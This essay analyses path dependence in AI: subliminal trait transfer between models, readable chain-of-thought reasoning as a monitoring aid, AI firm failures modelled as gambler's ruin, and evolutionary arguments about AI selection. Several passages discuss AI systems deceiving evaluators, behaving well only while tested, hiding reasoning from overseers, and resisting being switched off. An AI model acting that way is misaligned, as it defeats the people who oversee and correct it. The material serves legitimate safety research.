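Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained on another model's text can acquire that model's traits even when the text has no visible connection with them, an effect they called subliminal learning. A developer who removes all the text that looks harmful may therefore still pass on harmful traits.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only replies made up entirely of properly formatted numbers, and used 10,000 of them to train a student, which was a copy of the same model without the instruction about the animal. They then asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9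 percent of its answers before training and, at the most favourable setting, in about 50 percent after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher.

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation relies on the student and teacher having started with the same weights. In a simplified version, the teacher is the original model with a small change $\delta$ to its weights. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on some text respond to a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original's by about $J\delta$. If the student begins with the original weights and takes a small step to reduce its squared difference from the teacher, its own weights move in the direction $J^{\top}J\delta$. Comparing this with the teacher's change gives

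$$\delta \cdot J^{\top}J\delta = \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

Because a squared length cannot be negative, imitating the teacher on any text, even lists of numbers, never moves the student directly against the teacher's change and usually moves it partly in the same direction. This guarantee does not hold for a student with different starting weights, because its $J$ is different.

Cloud and colleagues' results were consistent with this explanation, since they did not find transfer between models with independent starting weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later found that shared starting weights help transfer a great deal but are not necessary for it. They used small models and counted how often a student came to favour the target animal more strongly than every comparison student did. The comparison students were trained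 on numbers from a teacher with no such preference.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every comparison student | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

When the students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers, those that shared the teacher's model had no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs tested this way.

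Part of the signal lies in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with the biased teacher's frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. These lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in one family of models but only 5 to 36 percent in another, so some models must rely more on patterns within the lists.

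The effect can be fragile. LoRA is a training method that saves compute by leaving a model's original weights alone and training a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that transfer depended on the size of this addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. Transfer also depended on context, with wolf answers falling from 50 percent to 13 percent at the same setting when they left out the default instruction that the student had seen in training. Tang and colleagues did obtain transfer while training all the weights, which rules out LoRA as the sole cause. However, they used a far smaller model, and their strongest transfers between different models often came after long training that damaged the student's command of language.

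Traits could be more likely to transfer in commercial distillation than in these experiments because it uses a wider range of questions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the questions cover many subjects. Student models may also pick up more than the original trait, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that related traits often become more likely too. But almost all the measurements here concern preferences for animals, with a few for trees and colours, so they do not establish that honesty or willingness to help with dangerous requests would transfer as easily.

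### What inheritance does to safety

Suppose an early leader's assistant reliably refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. Its refusals end up on the web and in distillation data, so a later developer's model may tend to refuse such requests before the developer has done any safety work. All later developers then have less of that work to do. Later models can also pick up faults this way, such as flattering users, inventing facts, or failing to recognise disguised dangerous requests.

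Shared faults are a particular problem when one model checks another. If three assistants each miss 10 percent of disguised dangerous requests and make their mistakes independently, all three will miss the same request 0.1 percent of the time. If they have inherited the same blind spot, that rises to 10 percent. But inheritance can also help against a person who tries one assistant after another until one complies. That person succeeds 27 percent of the time if the mistakes are independent, compared with 10 percent if all three assistants miss the same requests.

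A developer may have trouble predicting what a student model will inherit from its teacher. Tang and colleagues taught teacher models a preference through specially written documents. Moving the relevant statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers about equally biased, but their students acquired much less of the preference. Testing the teachers' behaviour would not have revealed this difference, and a developer who distils a competitor's model usually knows nothing about its training documents.

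Later training can also overwrite what a model inherited. An early leader's cautious habits may give other developers a safer starting point, but each still has to decide whether to keep those habits.

### Reasoning that people can read

Some safety properties depend on a model's architecture. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can check these steps, or have another model check them, for signs of trouble such as a plan to cheat on a test.

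Reading a model's written reasoning helps people supervise it because a transformer can do only a limited amount of reasoning without writing. Suppose a transformer has 80 layers. Each word passes through the layers once, and a later word can use an earlier word's internal results only in a higher layer than the one that produced them. A chain of more than 80 steps, each depending on the last, must therefore pass through at least one written word. The transformer was designed for better and faster machine translation, so this benefit for supervision is a side effect.

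A different architecture could let models reason without writing out their intermediate steps. A word from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information, while the internal state that produced it may consist of thousands of numbers. Researchers have built experimental models that feed this state directly back into the network, which preserves more of the intermediate work but leaves no text for a person to read. If such a design became cheaper or more capable, developers who kept the readable one for safety would give up that advantage. A company could also switch without changing its product's name or interface, so customers might not notice.

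A model's written reasoning can be incomplete, or can give a plausible argument for an answer that the model reached in some other way. Training that rewards only correct answers may also let the writing drift away from ordinary language. The experiments with numbers also show that text can affect another model through patterns no human reader would spot. Still, developers can find some problems by reading a transformer's written steps, and they would lose that opportunity with an architecture that did not need them.

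### Do designs last because they work best?

One objection to path dependence is that developers keep copying the transformer, human feedback and the helpful assistant because they work. The transformer displaced an entrenched competitor. In 2020 Hooker warned that many areas of AI were getting smaller returns from larger networks, but developers have since made transformers far larger and more capable. Companies that spend billions on training have a strong reason to switch to something better.

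This argument is strong for architectures that companies have seriously tested at large scale. It is weaker for those that haven't been, because a disappointing early trial can stop people from learning how good an option is. It also provides little evidence about properties that customers don't pay for. For example, the best architecture for writing code can still be harder to supervise than one that lost.

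To separate merit from the hardware lottery, researchers could train competing architectures on several kinds of chip and compare how much computation and money each takes to reach the same quality. If the transformer did best on every chip, that would be evidence that it succeeded on merit, while hardware would explain part of its success if the ranking changed with the chip. American restrictions on chip exports to China may provide a natural version of this test, because Chinese developers who rely on domestic chips might come to prefer different architectures.

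Unequal effort is harder to correct for. Researchers can give two designs the same computing budget, but as Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out, one will still have had far more hours of human work. It might be better to compare how much each design improves with another year of work. The comparison would have to continue after the neglected design had made its easiest gains, since these would at first make it look more promising than it is.

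Useless behaviours that models share are better evidence of inheritance than useful ones. Every company might teach its assistant to be polite because customers like politeness, but no company benefits when its model gives a competitor's name as its own. Shared false claims or refusals of the same harmless request would be evidence of inheritance for the same reason. A more direct test would be to train two models with the same method, one on text from before ChatGPT's release and one on later text, keeping the subject matter as similar as possible. Any difference in how often they refused requests would give an estimate of how much later models inherit from earlier assistants.

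## What is lost when an AI firm fails

The technical lead in AI keeps passing from one company to another, so falling behind has often been temporary for companies that stayed in business. A company that closes during a bad year cannot benefit when conditions improve, even if customers then want exactly what it sold. Its design may still survive if other companies have copied it or hire the people who built it.

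### The gambler's ruin

The gambler's ruin is a problem in probability about how likely someone is to run out of money. Suppose that a firm has $k$ units of cash. In each round it gains a unit with probability $p$ or loses one with probability $1-p$, and it closes permanently when it has none left. Columbia University's *Gambler’s Ruin Problem*, a set of lecture notes, shows that if $p$ is above one half, the firm eventually fails with probability

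$$\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k.$$

To see why, let $\rho$ be the chance that a firm with a single unit eventually fails. It can lose that unit straight away, with probability $1-p$. Or it can gain a second unit, with probability $p$, and later lose both. Losing two units means losing one and then losing another, which has probability $\rho^2$. Therefore

$$\rho = (1-p) + p\rho^2,$$

which has two solutions, $1$ and $(1-p)/p$. The smaller one is correct when $p$ is above one half, because a firm that gains money on average has some chance of never running out. A firm with $k$ units has to lose one unit $k$ times over, which gives the formula.

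| Chance of a gain in each round | Fails with 3 units | Fails with 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55% | 13% |
| 0.53 | 70% | 30% |

Suppose, as an illustration, that the cost of safety, in money or lost sales, lowers a firm's chance of a gain from 0.55 to 0.53. If this firm and a less careful competitor each have ten units of cash, the careful firm is more than twice as likely to fail. But it is much less likely to fail than a less careful firm with three units, which fails 55 percent of the time. To offset the cost of safety, the careful firm needs about two-thirds more cash than its competitor, or about five units for every three.

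Luck matters most to a firm with little cash. If the less careful firm has three units of cash, its chance of failing drops to 45 percent after a gain in the first round and rises to 67 percent after a loss. For a firm with ten units, the chance is 11 percent after a first-round gain and 16 percent after a loss.

Larger bets also make a firm more likely to fail. If the firm with ten units and a 0.55 chance of gaining in each round stakes two units at a time instead of one, it will go bankrupt once it has had five more losses than gains, and its chance of failing rises from 13 percent to 37 percent. An AI developer that commits most of its money to one training run is making a similarly large bet.

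When $p$, the chance of a gain, is one half or less, the firm is certain to fail eventually, however much cash it starts with. In the model, a safety cost that lowers $p$ from 0.51 to 0.49 would therefore make failure certain, though a rich firm might last a very long time first.

The model doesn't account for firms' ability to cut costs or borrow when cash runs low, or for recessions, which can hurt all firms at once. It also leaves out the possibility that safety spending raises $p$ by preventing lawsuits or accidents that would have cost more.

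Anthropic, a leading developer, had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It had also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its cash and investments would cover the first year's payments almost twice over, but only 15 percent of the total. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

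In November Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, invested another $26 billion. Some of these investors also sell Anthropic chips or computing power, so they have more than one reason to keep it in business, and few small developers have such backers.

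A stock market listing doesn't guarantee that a company can raise money later. The investment firm Truist looked at 32 of the biggest share listings, according to *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a republished CBS report. Shares in more than half of those companies fell by at least 50 percent at some point in the first year. Such a fall wouldn't close a company, but it would make selling more shares an expensive way to pay for computing.

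### Luck among the survivors

A firm that survives hasn't necessarily chosen well. Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that firms survive if they make a profit, whatever reasoning led them to it. They only have to do better than their actual competitors, not make the largest possible profit, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. The more uncertain the world is, Alchian thought, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than to people who gather facts and plan carefully.

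The economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they chose at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If the petrol then moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers can set off again. A closed AI firm cannot restart as easily, because it has usually lost its staff and its computing contracts, while a stranded traveller still has a car.

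A company can also survive for a long time through luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years. A company's age is therefore weak evidence of good judgement unless one knows how many companies started and what risks they took.

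Alchian thought survival could be predictable. Someone who knows where the petrol is can predict which travellers will get through without knowing their plans. Likewise, if investors finance only fast growth, an observer can expect slow-growing AI firms to disappear, although luck may determine which fast-growing ones remain.

The most successful firms may owe even more to luck than ordinary survivors do. In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) modelled a game of many rounds in which chance affected results and success made further success more likely. The most skilled players tended to finish in a second tier. As Time's *We Should Follow Those Who Finish Second, Not First* explains, the players at the very top had often had lucky breaks early on or taken big risks that happened to pay off.

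A simple example shows how risk-taking can produce this result. Suppose 320 cautious firms each grow by 10 percent a year, while 320 reckless firms each take a yearly gamble that is equally likely to double their size or close them. After five years, all the cautious firms survive and are 61 percent larger. On average only ten reckless firms remain, but each is 32 times its original size. The ten biggest firms all followed a strategy that closed 97 percent of the firms that tried it and, on average across all of those firms, produced no growth.

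Self-reinforcing success can have the same effect without reckless bets. Warwick Business School's *Why following the market leader might not be your best business strategy* gives Microsoft as an example. An introduction to IBM's chairman gave it an early foothold in computing, and customers later kept choosing its products because they needed compatible software. Denrell explains on his website that an extreme result may reflect strong feedback more than exceptional skill. The leaders may still be better than average, however.

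*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) used a simulated industry of 50 firms to test whether repeated failures remove lucky but unskilled firms over time. Each firm had a skill of 0 or 1, with equal probability, plus an amount of luck that was set at random when it entered and never changed. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth.

When luck followed a bell curve, the proportion of skilled firms rose over time. When the researchers made extreme luck much more common, the proportion rose at first and then fell back towards one half, so firms that had lasted 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had lasted 20.

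This happens because a firm needs an extreme score to survive that many cuts, and skill adds only one point. With bell-curve luck, about 94 percent of new firms that score above 3 are skilled. With the more extreme kind of luck, the figure is 59 percent for scores above 3 and 53 percent for scores above 10. But when firms drew fresh luck in every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising under both kinds. So the harm comes from luck that lasts, such as a head start that keeps bringing in customers.

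Denrell and colleagues also describe an earlier simulation by Denrell and the organisation theorist James March, which bears more directly on safety. Some firms had a technology with a fixed payoff, and others had one whose payoff was low at first but rose with use. Many firms with the improving technology failed before it became the better one. A safety method that is expensive at first and gets cheaper with practice could disappear the same way, unless its owner has enough cash to wait.

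### What outlived the early AI companies

Companies that failed decades ago show more clearly than recent ones which parts of a design last. Around 1980, people from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory founded Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. to sell computers built for LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Ordinary workstations soon became fast enough to run LISP more cheaply. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993.

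The special hardware largely disappeared with its makers, but LISP remained in use. Programmers had agreed on a common version of the language that ran on many kinds of computer. Automatic memory management, which these machines supported in hardware, is now a normal part of languages such as Java and Python. The technique was older than either company, so it would probably have survived without them.

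Thinking Machines, founded in 1983 and unrelated to the recent AI company with a similar name, built computers with up to 65,536 simple processors working at once. Its founder, Danny Hillis, wanted to use them for artificial intelligence. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Sun Microsystems took on many of its engineers. The rest of the company turned to software, and Oracle bought that software in 1999.

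Hillis and his colleague Guy Steele had published an account in 1986 of how to program such machines. The basic approach, applying the same operation to thousands of pieces of data at once, survived and is now used to train neural networks on graphics chips. The chip makers may have developed it independently of Thinking Machines, since video games gave them their own reason to do so.

### What recent exits left behind

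Several parts of an AI firm can survive separately.

| What the firm had | How it can survive | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Another company hires the team | The team scatters |
| Model weights | The firm published them, or a buyer keeps them in use | Nobody pays to run or store them |
| Code and patents | The firm released the code, or a buyer develops it | A buyer puts them aside |
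| Customers | A new owner continues the service | The service shuts down |
| Safety commitments | A new owner adopts them, or the law requires them | No one has to keep them |

Staff sometimes leave long before a firm closes. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders and most of the employees of Inflection, which made a friendly chatbot called Pi. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models. Inflection survived and kept Pi running, but it stopped competing to build the most capable models and turned to selling AI to businesses.

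Google made a similar deal that year with Character.AI, whose customers talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had founded the company in 2021. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license its technology and rehire them (Forristal, *The AI graveyard*). *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (McKim, 2026) describes the deal as an unusual way of "acquiring" a company with millions of users.

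Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Ruwitch (2026), in *An AI chatbot files for bankruptcy*, points to a string of legal challenges and the loss of its top people. The company filed under US Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises a plan for its debts, so the service could continue under a new owner. Disney is a possible buyer, according to РБК-Украина's *Кладбище ИИ*, a Ukrainian article on failed AI products. Disney had earlier demanded by letter that Character.AI stop using Disney characters.

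Model weights are much easier to preserve if the developer has already published them. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, ran short of money in 2024 before new investors rescued it. If the rescue had failed, anyone who had downloaded Stable Diffusion would still have had a copy. Several of the researchers who had created Stable Diffusion left and founded Black Forest Labs, which released a new image generator that year.

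A failed firm's code and patents usually go to a buyer, who may use them for something else. HP bought the software and patents of Humane, which made the AI Pin, a small assistant worn on clothing. The pins stopped working as assistants in February 2025, when Humane turned off the servers they relied on.

The fate of Tachyum's work is less certain. The company spent eight years designing a processor called Prodigy, but its Slovak subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 without demonstrating a working chip. A parent company in the Cayman Islands holds the patents but also faces liquidation proceedings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tachyum, developer of heavily-delayed universal Prodigy processor, voluntarily files for bankruptcy* (2026). Liquidators might sell the patents to repay creditors, and a buyer could continue the design, use parts of it or do nothing with it. In an auction,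 the patents would go to the highest bidder, who might not be the one most likely to build the chip.

Customers can lose a service quickly even if they can keep their own work. Rocket, an Indian company whose AI builds apps from written descriptions, plans to close on 31 December 2026 and has told users to save their code and data before then. It says it had only a couple of months of cash left when investors cancelled a funding round because its chief executive had fallen seriously ill. In the gambler's-ruin model, Rocket would be a player with so little money left that one loss could bankrupt it.

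However, Realtid's *Lovable-konkurrent lägger ned*, a Swedish news report, cites an Indian business site's claim that the talks collapsed after a financial review found discrepancies, including annual revenue far below what Rocket had shown investors. Rocket denies this and says the review was never finished. If the discrepancies were real, luck played a much smaller part in the failure. Builder.ai, a London company that also sold app development, became insolvent in 2025 after a lender seized most of its cash. It too had reportedly overstated its sales.

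A takeover usually does less damage than a closure, at least at first, because people can go on using the product. In 2026 SpaceX bought Cursor, a program for writing software with AI, and Nvidia announced its purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Neither purchase was a bankruptcy, but a new owner may favour its own business. Cursor has offered its users models from competing developers, while SpaceX makes the Grok models. Hugging Face stores many of the published weights that could outlive their developers, so Nvidia's policies will affect how easy those weights are to find, although existing copies would remain on other people's computers.

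Sometimes a product closes because other products now offer its function. Relay, which automated office tasks, shut down in August 2026 after large platforms had built in similar features. In the same month, OpenAI closed its separate web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, and moved its most useful features into ChatGPT. Counting these two closures as lost designs would overstate how many designs had disappeared.

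Safety commitments are the hardest part to pass on, because each is a promise by a particular organisation. In July 2023, Inflection was one of seven companies that made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. Most of its staff later moved to Microsoft, another of the seven, so the move made less difference than it might have. A team that joins a company with weaker rules has to work under those rules.

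Anthropic has tried to build a commitment into its ownership. The Tech Portal reports that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from ordinary shareholders, elects four of the company's seven directors, and that public shareholders cannot outvote it. This offers some protection from investors who want less spending on safety, but would offer much less in a bankruptcy. A buyer of Claude's weights would not inherit a board elected by the trust, and could train away whatever refusals Anthropic had trained into the model.

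### Has a failure removed a safer design?

None of the exits described here clearly removed a safer design from use. Other exits may have done so, but they would be hard to identify. Someone would need to have tested the failed firm's safeguard against its competitors' before the firm closed, then checked whether anyone else adopted it. Small companies that are running out of money rarely get this kind of scrutiny.

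Ollie, an AI assistant that emphasised privacy, is the closest recent candidate for a safer AI system lost through business failure. It announced its closure soon after Character.AI's bankruptcy. Forristal reports that its chief executive, Bill Lennon, blamed competition, writing, "We got close, but ultimately couldn't keep up." But a company can advertise privacy without protecting it better than others, and privacy is only one part of safety. Knowing what Ollie did with personal data, and whether its former users can get the same protection elsewhere, would help show what was lost.

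The LISP computers are a more interesting candidate because their safety advantage was technical. Their hardware checked what type of data a program was handling and whether it was reading beyond the end of a list. Such checks prevent a class of errors that attackers still use to break into computers. Researchers at Cambridge and SRI International have worked since 2010 on building related protections into modern processors. However, the LISP computers did little to protect one user's programs from another's. Cheaper workstations had also won most of the customers before the bankruptcies, so the design would probably have disappeared anyway.

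Character.AI's bankruptcy could be an example of a failure that does some good. Families have sued the company, alleging that its chatbots contributed to suicides and self-harm among teenagers. If the lawsuits helped to close an unsafe service, the courts did some of what safety advocates want a market to do. But the company had also lost its founders, and the bankruptcy filing alone does not show how much each problem contributed. The bankruptcy also leaves Google's licence to the technology in place.

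### Ideas can outlive firms

One counterargument is that little is lost when an AI firm fails, because researchers publish many of their methods and competitors are eager to hire the firm's staff. Shazeer helped write the 2017 paper on the transformer at Google, used that experience to build Character.AI, and then took what he had learned back to Google. Character.AI stayed in business after he left, but even if it had closed, every major developer would still have had the transformer.

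A design is more likely to survive if several firms copy it, even if each firm is fragile. If three firms each have a 30 percent chance of failing, and their failures are independent, a design that only one of them uses has a 30 percent chance of losing its only user, while a design that all three use has less than a 3 percent chance of losing all its users. AI firms' failures are unlikely to be independent, though, because many rely on the same investors and chip suppliers. If a financial crash caused all three firms to fail together, the extra copies would give no protection.

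When an AI firm fails, other companies are most likely to preserve its published methods if they want to use them. Details that the team never wrote down are more easily lost, such as why it stopped using a particular test or which kinds of training data caused trouble. A company that hires a few members of the team will get some of this knowledge, but it chooses people for the work it plans to do. If it wants a better coding assistant, it has little reason to hire the person who knew how to make the old chatbot safer.

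Knowledge of what went wrong can be especially hard to recover. *Time* describes how the business press published many reports of savings from quality circles, in which groups of workers meet to improve their methods, but none of failures during the seven years when the circles were most popular. Other companies had to discover the failures themselves. If an AI firm abandons a safety method just before it closes, its competitors may also have to discover for themselves what went wrong with the method, or they may wrongly believe that it caused the closure.

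A firm can prevent some of this loss if it acts while it still has money. Rocket's owners chose to close it while it could still pay its debts, and they appointed an outside party to manage the closure. An AI developer in the same position could pay a few people to write up its safety tests and failed experiments before they left. Publishing the model weights as well would preserve more but would also let anyone remove the safeguards.

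## Does competition select against safety, or does chance decide?

If skipping precautions reliably helps an AI developer grow, luck may have little effect on how safe AI becomes. A careful firm could take an early lead by chance, but less careful competitors would keep gaining on it, and it would hardly matter which firms they were. Hendrycks (2023) makes this case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* by applying the theory of evolution to AI.

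### Hendrycks's argument

The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of them requires genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three.

AI systems vary because firms adapt them to different jobs and give them different limits. For example, a less scrupulous firm might instruct its AI agent to avoid getting caught breaking the law, rather than to obey it. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers reuse architectures, training data and old models. Some systems also spread faster than others, and biologists use the word "fitness" for the rate at which a variant spreads. An AI system can gain fitness by being useful, but also by only seeming useful, or by making its owner's business so dependent on it that nobody dares to switch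 it off.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. An agent that breaks the law when it can get away with it has every option a law-abiding agent has and a few more, so it should usually get better results for the firm that runs it.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the central equation for the evolution of traits, gives the size of the effect. Let $z$ be 1 for a safe design and 0 for an unsafe one, so that the average $\bar z$ is the share of designs that are safe. If $f$ is a design's fitness and $\bar f$ the average fitness, the share changes in each generation by

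$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\, z\right) + T.$$

The covariance is the effect of selection, and it is negative when safe designs spread more slowly. $T$ is the effect of changes developers make between generations, such as adding a safeguard. Suppose half of all designs are safe and have a fitness of 0.9, against 1 for the rest. Selection alone reduces the safe share to 47.4 percent in one generation and to about 11 percent in twenty. But if developers add the safeguard to 5 percent of the unsafe designs in each generation, $T$ exactly cancels the loss, and the share stays at 50 percent.

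Hendrycks's conclusion conflicts with the claim that chance decides. He imagines a well-funded laboratory called OpenMind that is first to build human-level AI. Its trustworthy researchers make the system benevolent and sell it cheaply enough that nobody else bothers to build one, so their intentions shape nearly all advanced AI. An early lead would then determine how safe AI is. Hendrycks thinks this scenario is highly improbable because he expects many AI agents to develop gradually and side by side. He predicts that if some developers build altruistic agents, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

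Hendrycks's example of web browsers supports the idea that selection can overcome an early lead. Microsoft made Internet Explorer hard to remove from its computers, and some websites worked only with it, yet Google's Chrome displaced it. Microsoft's later browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. But Hendrycks also mentions that Internet Explorer had a reputation for being vulnerable to security threats, so selection seems to have favoured the safer product in this case.

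His evidence from the history of AI supports the opposite conclusion. Programmers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was far stronger and much harder to understand, and large language models later acquired skills that their developers had not expected. This is good evidence that people will accept opaque systems in return for better performance, but weaker evidence about competition between systems of similar ability that differ in safety, because an inspectable chess program could not do the work of a chatbot.

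### Breeding instead of natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. They point out that dog breeding meets them too and has produced many meek and obedient breeds. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness.

Boudry and Friederich argue that selection tends to produce selfish creatures when it is blind. Domestic animals evolve differently because people control which of them reproduce. Boudry and Friederich regard AI systems as domesticated too, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Engineers can also partly foresee what a change will do, while mutations are undirected. And companies borrow ideas from each other's products, so a technology's family tree is much more tangled than that of most animals. A company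 could copy a competitor's faster training method without also copying its poor safety testing.

Domestication does not guarantee safety, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. This admission weakens their reply as a defence of market competition. Even if developers won't accidentally breed AI systems with a drive to dominate, a developer that wants revenue can knowingly choose a design whose risks fall on strangers, and that design can spread without any blind process.

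Hendrycks also suggests that an AI system might deceive people by behaving well only while they were testing it, much as Volkswagen installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers responding effectively, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this. However, a system can mislead people without any hidden plan. If users reward answers that agree with them, flattering systems will spread, whether or not anyone notices the flattery.

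Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. They call this "going feral", a term for animals that escape and breed on their own. Feral AI systems competing for computing time and money could evolve to resist being switched off, which would be a grave danger. Even then, Boudry and Friederich think intelligent systems might plan their own evolution rather than leave it to blind selection. Their reply to Hendrycks therefore depends on people keeping control over which systems get copied.

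### AI systems that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a situation in which AI systems design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each design's successors receive. People could keep that control and still lose much of their influence over what the new systems are like.

Harris places all possible programs on a tree. Each program has branches leading to the programs it might design, and each branch has a probability. Nothing ever leads back, because a program that substantially redesigns itself is very unlikely to arrive at an earlier version again. Let $Q_{nm}$ be the probability that program $m$ designs program $n$, and let $f_m$ be the computing power that people allow $m$'s successors. The amount of program $n$ in the next generation is then

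$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t).$$

A program's own fitness does not determine its long-run success, because its descendants may be better or worse than it is. Harris measures long-run success with the lineage exponent,

$$g = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z(s)^{1/s},$$

where $Z(s)$ is the total amount of a program's descendants after $s$ generations, starting from one unit of the program. This is the average factor by which the lineage grows per generation.

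For example, suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation there are 3 units of A's descendants and 1 unit of B's. B's lineage leads by 4 to 3 after three generations and by 512 to 3 after ten. A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2, so B's descendants eventually take over even though A did much better at first.

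Fitness does not necessarily rise over time in this model. If each program can design only one successor, and each successor is a little worse than its parent, fitness falls with each generation because there are no alternatives to select among. Harris shows that one extra assumption, which he calls $\eta$-locking, prevents this. Every program must have at least some fixed chance, $\eta$, of producing a "locked" copy of itself that has the same fitness and only ever produces more copies like it. The term is unrelated to customer lock-in.

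Locked copies preserve a lineage's progress. If a program with a fitness of 2 appears, its locked copies double every generation, while locked copies with a fitness of 1.9 multiply by 1.9. After a hundred generations, the ratio of the first group to the second has grown by a factor of about 169. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit, the average fitness of the population approaches the highest reachable value.

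A program is reachable only if repeated redesign of the starting program eventually produces it. A different starting program may have a different set of reachable programs, and so a different best one. Development can therefore be path dependent even when selection is strong enough to find the best reachable program.

If several starting programs compete, Harris treats them as branches of one larger tree, and the highest value any of them can reach prevails. This result requires every lineage to stay in the competition. In his equations, a lineage can shrink to a tiny share of the population, but bad luck never removes it. In the example above, B's lineage has only a quarter of the population after the first generation. If B's developer went bankrupt then, the lineage with the better future would be lost.

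The fittest design may not be the best for people. Harris considers a case where fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. If the two parts evolve independently and the locking condition holds, both approach their highest reachable values. He suggests allocating computing power according to objective tests instead of human judgement. AI systems might still cheat on the tests, but selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving people.

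This result assumes that deception raises fitness on average. If evaluators caught and penalised it often enough to reverse that, selection in the same model would favour honesty. Harris warns that high average fitness gives little protection if a single badly misaligned program can cause a catastrophe. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and the merging of code from different lineages, so it doesn't cover the borrowing between companies that Boudry and Friederich emphasise.

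### How many competitors it takes for selection to beat luck

Drift occurs when chance, rather than the designs' traits, changes which designs survive. The Moran process, a standard model from population genetics, includes both selection and drift. Applied to AI, it describes a market with $N$ places, each held by either a safer or a less safe design. When a place falls vacant at random, a copy of one of the existing designs fills it. A design is more likely to be copied the fitter it is and the more places it already has.

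Let $r$ be the fitness of the safer design relative to the other. Whenever the number of places held by the safer design changes, it rises by one with probability $r/(1+r)$ and falls by one with probability $1/(1+r)$. If $r$ is 0.9, these probabilities are 47.4 and 52.6 percent. This is the gambler's ruin again, except that the process also ends if the safer design takes every place.

To find the chance of that, let $i$ be the number of safer places and consider the quantity $(1/r)^i$. After a change it equals, on average,

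$$\frac{r}{1+r}\left(\frac1r\right)^{i+1} + \frac{1}{1+r}\left(\frac1r\right)^{i-1} = \left(\frac1r\right)^i,$$

so its expected value never changes. At the end it is either $(1/r)^N$, if the safer design has taken every place, or 1, if it has none. The safer design therefore takes every place with probability

$$P = \frac{(1/r)^i - 1}{(1/r)^N - 1}.$$

| Number of places | Safer design 10% less fit | Safer design 1% less fit |
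|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42% | 49% |
| 10 | 37% | 49% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 38% |

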